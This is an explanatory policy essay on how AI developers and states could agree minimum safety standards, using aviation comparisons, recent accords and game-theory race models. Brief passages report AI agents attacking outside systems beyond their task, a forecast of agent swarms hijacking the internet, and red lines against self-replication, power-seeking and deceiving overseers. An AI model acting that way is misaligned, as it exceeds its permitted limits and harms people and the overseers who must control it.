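# Minimum safety standards for advanced AI: how developers and states could agree on them

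## What a minimum safety standard is and which disasters it targets

A minimum safety standard for advanced AI is a rule that every party to an agreement must follow. The parties can be companies, states or a mixture. The companies are mostly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies compete for customers, and governments compete for economic and military advantage. A minimum standard leaves nearly all of that competition alone but rules out a few ways of getting ahead, such as releasing a model without first testing whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

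A minimum safety standard differs from best practice, which is what the most careful developers do and which others don't have to copy. Aviation makes the same distinction, and a minimum for AI would correspond to what the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, calls a Standard. ICAO's member states regard Standards as necessary and "will conform" to them. ICAO also issues Recommended Practices, which it defines as desirable and to which states "will endeavour to conform".

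Full regulation covers much more than a minimum standard. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), which sets out what the United Kingdom should do about AI, covers copyright, discrimination, misinformation and disrupted labour markets as well as the most advanced models. A ban forbids the activity itself. Some campaigners want states to postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by international agreement, possibly for decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A minimum standard can still include a red line, which bans one use or behaviour outright.

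### The four parts, in aviation and in AI

A minimum standard has four parts: what it covers, what it requires, how compliance is checked, and what happens after a breach. Aviation standards have all four. The US aviation statute directs the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set "minimum standards required in the interest of safety". These cover aircraft, engines and propellers, and their requirements concern design, materials, construction, performance and, more recently, cybersecurity. For example, the FAA requires the maker of a large airliner to show that everyone can get out of a full cabin within 90 seconds.

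The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, only after it finds that the aircraft performs properly and meets the minimum standards. According to the text on govinfo, the agency must either run the tests it considers necessary or make the applicant run them. The FAA can also ground aircraft that fall short, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months from March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. A minimum standard can still fail, as it did when the FAA certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

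An AI agreement can be broken down into the same four parts. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord covers frontier models during training and deployment. The listed risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. To check this, each company needs an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board.

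The fourth part has almost no content. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcement; "morally binding" was Trump's phrase. In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Because the standards are "internal", six companies could each adopt their own minimum and still have no common one, although they have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards.

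### Which disasters

The outcome that worries the most governments is a mass-casualty attack in which AI helps the attackers make the weapon. Making a pathogen or a nerve agent takes expertise that few would-be attackers have, and a capable model could provide some of it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, surveyed national policies and reported that almost no government disputes this danger.

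Loss of control, which is harder to define, means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. That September, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and the incident behind it did little damage. GCSP described loss of control as the most debated risk on its list, though one that appears in national threat assessments.

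A small group could also use AI to seize power. A coup today requires the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a head of government or a company might need far fewer accomplices.

Another disaster is war between major powers, which AI could make more likely. A state might interpret an AI-run intrusion into its nuclear command system as the start of an attack, or it might strike first because it fears that a rival's AI will soon give that rival a decisive lead.

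Existing agreements cover this list unevenly. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, singles out loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The controls in the White House accord, as Mascellino describes them, have much the same targets. Neither agreement deals directly with a seizure of power or with war between states. One likely reason is that a rule against those outcomes would have to restrain the same heads of government and company leaders who sign the agreements.

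Researchers on s-risks (short for risks of astronomical suffering) use "worst outcomes" in yet another sense, to mean futures that contain suffering on a far greater scale than anything in history, for example among vast numbers of digital minds, if such minds can suffer. Humanity could survive and keep control of its machines in such a future.

It matters which disaster the drafters of a standard had in mind. A model that obeys its operators perfectly would pass any test for loss of control, but it would also be very useful to operators planning a coup. A developer's safety framework, its published plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results, can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, defined as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible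 harmful effects", and works back to the events that could produce them. The developer then sets its limits by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. It gives priority to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, to avoid spreading its efforts over risks it considers theoretical. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but the framework would not require any action on a danger outside the chosen scenarios.

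Parties may also rank the same dangers differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of signatories who weigh large-scale unemployment against the risk from rogue AI systems. They could sign the same text and later disagree about whether it had succeeded.

### The case for aiming low, and the case against

The American and Chinese governments would disagree about much of what counts as a disaster, since one side's lead in chips or military technology is a loss for the other. They would agree on a few outcomes, because neither gains from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls. An agreement can cover those outcomes alone, without requiring either side to approve of the other's aims or give up its own.

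There is some evidence that the parties' concerns overlap. GCSP found that policymakers in China, South Korea, the UAE, the United States and elsewhere have been writing rules around similar dangers, and cited a plan by Washington and Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. This is evidence of shared worry, but not of how much either side would give up. The parties also agree about outcomes, while rules have to govern conduct. Two states may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about whether training a particular model makes that more likely. Adding parties can shorten the list of disasters they all want to prevent, but can't lengthen it.

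The basic objection is that a minimum everyone accepts may be too weak to prevent anything. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Some of the wording supports this criticism. Developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that currently allows no independent evaluation has arguably promised very little. Their commitment to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, is firmer.

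Part of the objection rests on confusing a narrow standard with a lenient one. The FAA's minimum standards don't cover ticket prices, but they are very strict about evacuation. An AI minimum could likewise cover only two or three outcomes and be strict about each. The overlap argument only supports limiting the number of outcomes. In practice, though, the parties negotiate scope and strictness together, and if everyone must sign, whoever wants the least can block anything more.

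Defenders of a modest start reply that a weak minimum standard can be strengthened later. GCSP points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and added to them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the White House accord "a start", and it gained deadlines within ten weeks, though that is too short a time to show whether such pledges will lead to stronger rules or replace them. Critics fear they will replace them. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes, and quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

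The alternative to a weak common minimum may also be no common minimum. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined the thresholds companies have set for themselves, the measured capability levels at which extra duties begin. These differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to tell whether a model has crossed one. The researchers warned that a race to the bottom could follow without shared minimum thresholds. One of the researchers works at CeSIA, so the group that found the Paris text toothless has also helped work out what a stricter common standard might contain.

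### Pledge, law and treaty

How strongly a minimum standard binds depends a good deal on its legal form. A voluntary pledge binds only those who make it, and usually only for as long as they wish. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of customers or staff. The White House accord is a voluntary pledge, and so is the Paris Declaration, even though heads of government signed it. The Dutch government lists the declaration as a "diplomatic statement".

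A national law applies to every company within its reach, including those that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and regulators or courts can penalize violations. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters. New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to notify the authorities. Amodei wants federal law to go further by requiring testing and letting the government block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The article also anticipated the accusation that strict rules would lock in Anthropic's position. The main limit of a national law is that developers who neither work nor sell in the country can ignore it.

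A treaty binds states under international law, but it generally reaches companies only once each state has written the terms into its own rules. Even then, a treaty can leave room for exceptions. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, a state whose rules differ from an international Standard must notify ICAO immediately (ICAO, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*). A government may therefore depart from aviation's common minimum if it does so openly. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and puts forward a conditional treaty of its own.

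One form of standard can develop into another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that what states agree at summits could develop into common standards, much like the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Amodei's plan also progresses in steps, from a promise by one company to common standards among developers in democracies, with government support, and then to coordination with authoritarian states, though he says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

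The idea of a common minimum is older than the current models. In January 2017 researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up a set of principles, one of which asked teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. In July 2023 seven American companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. That November the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed. Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, signed the safety commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a promise to keep risks below thresholds set in advance. By mid-September 2026 the heads of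 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House accord followed on 29 September and the Paris Declaration, with nine governments and nine companies, on 9 November. In early December several leading developers, including Google and Nvidia, backed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse described the principles in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

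## Why rivals would accept a common minimum, and when they would not

The companies and governments that have signed these agreements still compete, and each could gain by quietly doing less than it promised. Whether a party keeps its promise depends largely on how bad a disaster would be for that party. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose two developers race for a prize worth 100. Each either keeps a common safety standard or cuts corners to go faster. If there is a disaster, the prize is wiped out and each developer loses a further amount, D, no matter who caused it. If both keep the standard, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If both cut corners, each still wins half the time, but the risk is 40%. If only one cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 25%.

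A developer's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of disaster times D. When both keep the standard, that comes to 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05D, or 47.5 − 0.05D. The same sum gives the other rows:

| What happens | Developer's payoff | D = 40 | D = 80 | D = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the standard | 47.5 − 0.05D | 45.5 | 43.5 | 41.5 |
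| It cuts corners, its rival doesn't | 60 − 0.25D | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| It keeps the standard, its rival doesn't | 15 − 0.25D | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Both cut corners | 30 − 0.4D | 14 | −2 | −18 |

If a developer expects its rival to keep the standard, keeping it too is better when 47.5 − 0.05D is more than 60 − 0.25D, which means D above 62.5. If it expects its rival to cut corners, keeping the standard is better only when 15 − 0.25D is more than 30 − 0.4D, which means D above 100.

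So when D is below 62.5, cutting corners is the better choice for each developer whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both complied (45.5 each rather than 14, at D = 40). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because a developer certain that its rival will comply still gains by cheating. Enforcement is needed to change the payoffs. At D = 40, an expected penalty above 4.5 would make complying the better choice if the rival complies, and one above 9 would make it the better choice even if the rival cheats.

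When D is between 62.5 and 100, each developer does best by keeping the standard if the other keeps it and dropping it if the other drops it. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The developers need assurance, meaning good evidence of what the other is doing, but they need less of it as D rises. At D = 65, a developer should keep the standard only if it is at least 91% confident that its rival will. The threshold falls to 46% at D = 80 and 10% at D = 95.

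Above 100, a developer does better by keeping the standard even if a rival breaks it. A developer would break it only by mistake, so accurate information about the dangers is enough to prevent this.

A D of 100 describes a disaster as bad as winning is good, and most people would consider a lost war or an engineered pandemic much worse than that. But the cutoffs also depend on the risk figures, which people dispute. If all three risks were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would rise to about 1,400 and 1,900. A developer that thinks the disaster is unlikely can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if it agrees that the disaster would be terrible. Officials might also accept a risk they know is large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

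D can also differ between developers. If it is 120 for one and 40 for the other, the first keeps the standard whatever the second does, and the second takes advantage of that.

### When the race goes on

At D = 40, neither developer has a reason to comply in a single race. But real developers race again with each generation of models, and the prospect of later races can partly substitute for a penalty. Suppose the two play the same game every month, with a chance δ of another round each time. Each meets the standard until it discovers that the other has cheated, and cuts corners from then on. Discovery takes k months.

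Let R be the 45.5 that each gets when both comply, T the 50 that a cheat gets, and P the 14 that each gets when both cut corners. A developer that complies earns R every month. A cheat earns T for k months and P afterwards. Adding up both streams, with each later month weighted by the chance of reaching it, complying is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P, which rearranges to δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 4.5/36 = 0.125.

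With δ = 0.7, δ^5 is 0.168 and δ^6 is 0.118, so cooperation holds if cheating is detected within five months and fails if detection takes six. With δ = 0.9, cooperation holds if detection takes up to nineteen months, and with δ = 0.5, only three. The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy, and it is hard for any method of checking compliance to provide both.

The model leaves out that there are more than two developers and that a standard can be partly kept. Its punishment, cutting corners forever, is also odd because it endangers the punisher. The most serious omission is that a disaster or a decisive win would end the game. If a disaster would end it, a developer that cheats puts its own future payoffs at risk. With D = 40 and δ = 0.7, complying is then worth about 136 in total and cheating at most about 105, even if nobody ever finds out. But if developers expect the next race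 to end the game with a decisive win, perhaps because the winner's AI would then improve itself faster than anyone can follow, they can't count on later retaliation to deter cheating. They are back in a single race, and at D = 40 both cut corners.

### Two views of openness

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has only one round. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as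 bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, a race erodes safety because the leader lowers its own safety to deter the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. That gamble is worth taking unless the leader's safety is already down to Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that level, and a narrower lead therefore makes the winner less safe.

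Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model for three levels of knowledge. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so, in most cases, do fewer teams. The surprise is in the columns. Ignorance is safest, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. (Between the other two columns the order can reverse. When both enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.)

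This result is only limited evidence against the transparency that most proposals for AI agreements call for, because the teams in the model never promise each other anything, so none of them can learn whether a rival is keeping its word. They also choose their safety level only once. And a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy, which corresponds to D = 0 in the worked game. This scoring is part of the reason Armstrong's teams are in a prisoner's dilemma.

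Openness looks much better in a paper by three researchers then at OpenAI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when a company should develop AI responsibly if its rivals might not. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. The company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. (The confidence levels given above for the stag hunt come from this formula.) Each term suggests something that makes cooperation more likely, and the paper names five factors:

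- High trust: p is high, because companies have shown each other what they intend and what they are doing.
- Shared upside: a is high, for example because customers pay more for safe products.
- Low exposure: b is not too bad, so a company that turns out to be cooperating alone loses little.
- Low advantage: c is low, because fines, liability or lost customers eat up what a cheat gains.
- Shared downside: d is low, because everyone would suffer if everyone cut corners.

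The factors affect one another. A company that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to trust it, and when one side visibly loses trust, the other tends to lose it too.

Drug companies also gain by being first to market, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive for them. Those pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. In the worked game, this means a company's own D may be far below society's.

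The paper acknowledges its simplifications. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although a company might fall short by accident, or an agreement might be too vague to show who has broken it. It also assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which isn't true in every market. According to the paper, real races should be easier to solve than its one-round example because repeated dealings let companies build trust and give them a reason to fear retaliation, though very rapid progress would remove much of that benefit.

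Later work partly explains why the two papers differ over openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover that they are close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled information about what a rival is doing. Their two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and each can respond to what it sees the other do. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

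The results fall into the same three ranges as the worked game. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense, even against a rival that never slows down. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other. The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example from that range, a leader facing a rival that never slows would earn 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 by racing on. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

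Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their newest models for a while, as AI companies do before a release. In the middle range, pacing can now survive only up to a maximum delay, much like the five months above. A firm that races in secret for longer than that builds a lead its rival can't undo. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the delay. So transparency about conduct helps when there is still time to respond to it. Armstrong's warning applies better to announcements of exactly who is ahead and by how much. A standard can require developers to reveal a lot about their conduct and fairly little about their position in the race, though a test of what a model can do reveals some of both.

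In the same model, delay can rule out a stable agreement to pace that would have been possible earlier. Once safety research has fallen far behind, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave its existing AI models dangerous in the meantime.

### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Theorists disagree about whether the race to advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, mostly because they make different assumptions about what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Under that definition, pausing for safety can only reduce a country's security, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for disaster, so it can't be used to test whether fear of disaster would change the result. Katzke and Futerman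 (2024) assumed instead that states put survival first, and concluded that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of games, and found that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit treatment of the harm a disaster would do. It models two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing brings none. What the states do depends on the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The paper's formulas give two cutoffs, about 1.6 and 8.9, if the states are level, the winner takes everything,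 and there is little doubt about what it takes to succeed. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the cutoffs, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. These cutoffs are higher than those in the worked game (62.5 and 100, or 0.625 and 1 on this scale), partly because racing is less dangerous here. If the winner takes only 70% of the advantage, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

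When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome appears, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it has much to lose, but the laggard gambles because it would probably lose a careful race. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. This is the most awkward result for a common minimum, because the party with the most advanced models may be willing to accept it while the one behind refuses.

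However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager described a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are large, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

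Roussel and colleagues conclude that states might rationally halt work on superintelligence, and that rising concern about AI is bringing this closer. However, their model is a single-round game that treats each state as one rational actor. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a halt. Anyone can check the formulas, but the optimistic reading of public opinion deserves more caution, because a poll showing that voters think AI threatens humanity doesn't measure how much military advantage they would give up for protection.

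*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the size of the disaster doesn't matter if everyone suffers it equally, because the loss then appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy. That doesn't happen in the worked game, because cutting corners raises the risk. It would happen if a single careless developer were as dangerous as two, with a 40% risk either way. Against a rival that cuts corners, the payoff would then be 12 − 0.4D for keeping the standard and 30 − 0.4D for cutting corners. The D terms cancel, so no disaster would be large enough to make keeping the standard alone worthwhile.

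This point matters a lot for unilateral restraint, but much less for agreements. With the same 40% figure, a developer whose rival complies should also comply for any D above about 1.4, so the game becomes a stag hunt at almost any severity of disaster. Fear of disaster could stop such a race, but only if each developer also has credible assurance that its rival will comply.

### The least willing party

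With more than two parties, one of them usually wants the agreement least. In a 1980 book about North-East Atlantic fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed what he called a law: when rules need the agreement of all significant parties, they "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). He assumed that a decision needs everyone's consent, that states weigh the likely consequences, and that each cares only about its own payoff. If four developers put D at 80 and a fifth puts it at 40, the fifth will refuse any rule that really slows it down, unless the others can pay it or penalize it.

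Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and pressure sometimes move a reluctant party, and in 1998 he narrowed his law to "pivotal" parties, those an agreement can't do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force although the United States had rejected it. For AI, it therefore matters who is pivotal. A minimum standard for frontier models can survive without a developer that is years behind the frontier, but probably not without one that is a few months behind, because the others would worry about being overtaken.

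Hovi and Sprinz identified several situations in which the law fails. Some bodies vote by majority, although unanimity or consensus was the working rule 79% of the time in a database of environmental agreements. A reluctant government can also lose its allies. In the 1980s, Britain was the European government least willing to limit pollution from large power plants, but it gave way after other members had compensated its former allies. The order of voting can also matter. Suppose two parties would both accept either a weak or a strong rule rather than none. If the weak rule comes up first, the party that wants more can vote it down, knowing that the other will then accept the strong one.

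Their most useful observation for a minimum standard is that a veto also protects existing rules. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could keep them there. Control over the outcome had passed from the member most reluctant to impose sanctions to the one keenest to keep them. This partly supports starting with a modest standard, which the veto would make hard to weaken but also hard to strengthen. However, the veto protects a standard only if leaving it has serious consequences. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord with fairly few consequences, and without agreement each company then decides for itself, as Underdal assumed.

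### Treaties that ask for little

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. In the 1990s the managerial school, a group of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes, took this record as evidence that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that states break rules because the text is unclear, because they lack the means to comply, or because circumstances have changed. They recommended consultation, practical help and transparency over punishment, which they considered too burdensome and which can set off a long series of retaliations.

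Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the compliance record may show only that most treaties require little. They imagined a school board member who helped cut orchestra rehearsals and decides that rehearsing is useless, because she hears no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Compliance therefore means little without considering a treaty's depth, the paper's term for how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

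Deeper treaties also increase the gain from cheating. In a model of two states that start with 100% tariffs, Downs and colleagues calculated that a threat of two periods of retaliation would sustain a 5% cut, and that even permanent retaliation could sustain a cut of at most about 37%. The same is true in the repeated game above. If a stricter standard slowed developers so much that a lone cheat won 90% of the time instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the required δ^k would rise from 0.125 to 0.276, and the developers would have to discover cheating within three months instead of five.

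The historical cases fit this pattern reasonably well. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. States made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made it easier to authorize retaliation against violators. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious, and its parties repeatedly violated it. The United States built two aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically.

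The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are awkward cases, because they made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but it exposes a weakness in their measure, which depends on what a state would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so a determined sceptic can always call a successful treaty shallow after the fact. They also conceded that new technologies, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined, though nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand.

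The two schools may be describing different games. Downs and colleagues admitted that their case "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists suppose. In a stag hunt, the managerial remedies should be enough, because each side wants to comply once it can see that the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, transparency helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. Regulators then required special ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, which supports the managerial school. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, which supports the other school.

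The argument about depth is a reason to compare what AI developers do under an agreement with what they did before it. A company that already had an internal safety team when it signed the White House accord did not have to change anything to comply with that part of the accord.

Downs and colleagues also suggested getting more depth by admitting only members that can keep a demanding rule. A small group could set a higher standard and enforce it. Outsiders to a trade agreement mostly forgo its benefits, but an AI developer outside the group could still cause the disaster its members were trying to prevent.

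## Which uses and models a standard covers

Proposals for AI agreements tend to begin with a few uses that nobody defends, because a narrower standard requires a reluctant party to give up less. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described four levels of agreement that governments might reach, in order of difficulty.

The easiest level would ban what he called "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", as ABC News reported, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for their usefulness in cyberattacks or biological attacks, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building more capable AI systems, would be harder still. The hardest level would be to pace or pause AI development as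 a whole.

Amodei defended the speed limit by comparing it with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argued that neither side would lose much strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow down. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but nobody has a comparable way to see how fast a company's research is going.

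Drafters also have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power to cap it, and describes it as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, this excludes research that AI greatly accelerates but people still take part in. Suppose AI does a share, s, of the research almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, or twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A speed limit that covers these cases has to be based on the acceleration itself or on a substitute for it. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait before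 it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which doesn't require measuring the acceleration.

A general pause would be hard to agree on but could be fairly easy to define. It could be set as a limit on the computing used in training, as in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A ban on helping with biological weapons has far more political support but is harder to define, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask a model many of the same questions.

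### Red lines

Scientists wrote the best-known lists of red lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced one in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work that led to modern AI, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They said that no AI system should:

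- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The French group CeSIA helped organize it.

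The call didn't specify where the lines should be, though its organizers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and self-replicating systems. Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that some line should exist. It also left the difficult drafting to governments. The voluntary White House accord and Paris Declaration partly overlap with the call.

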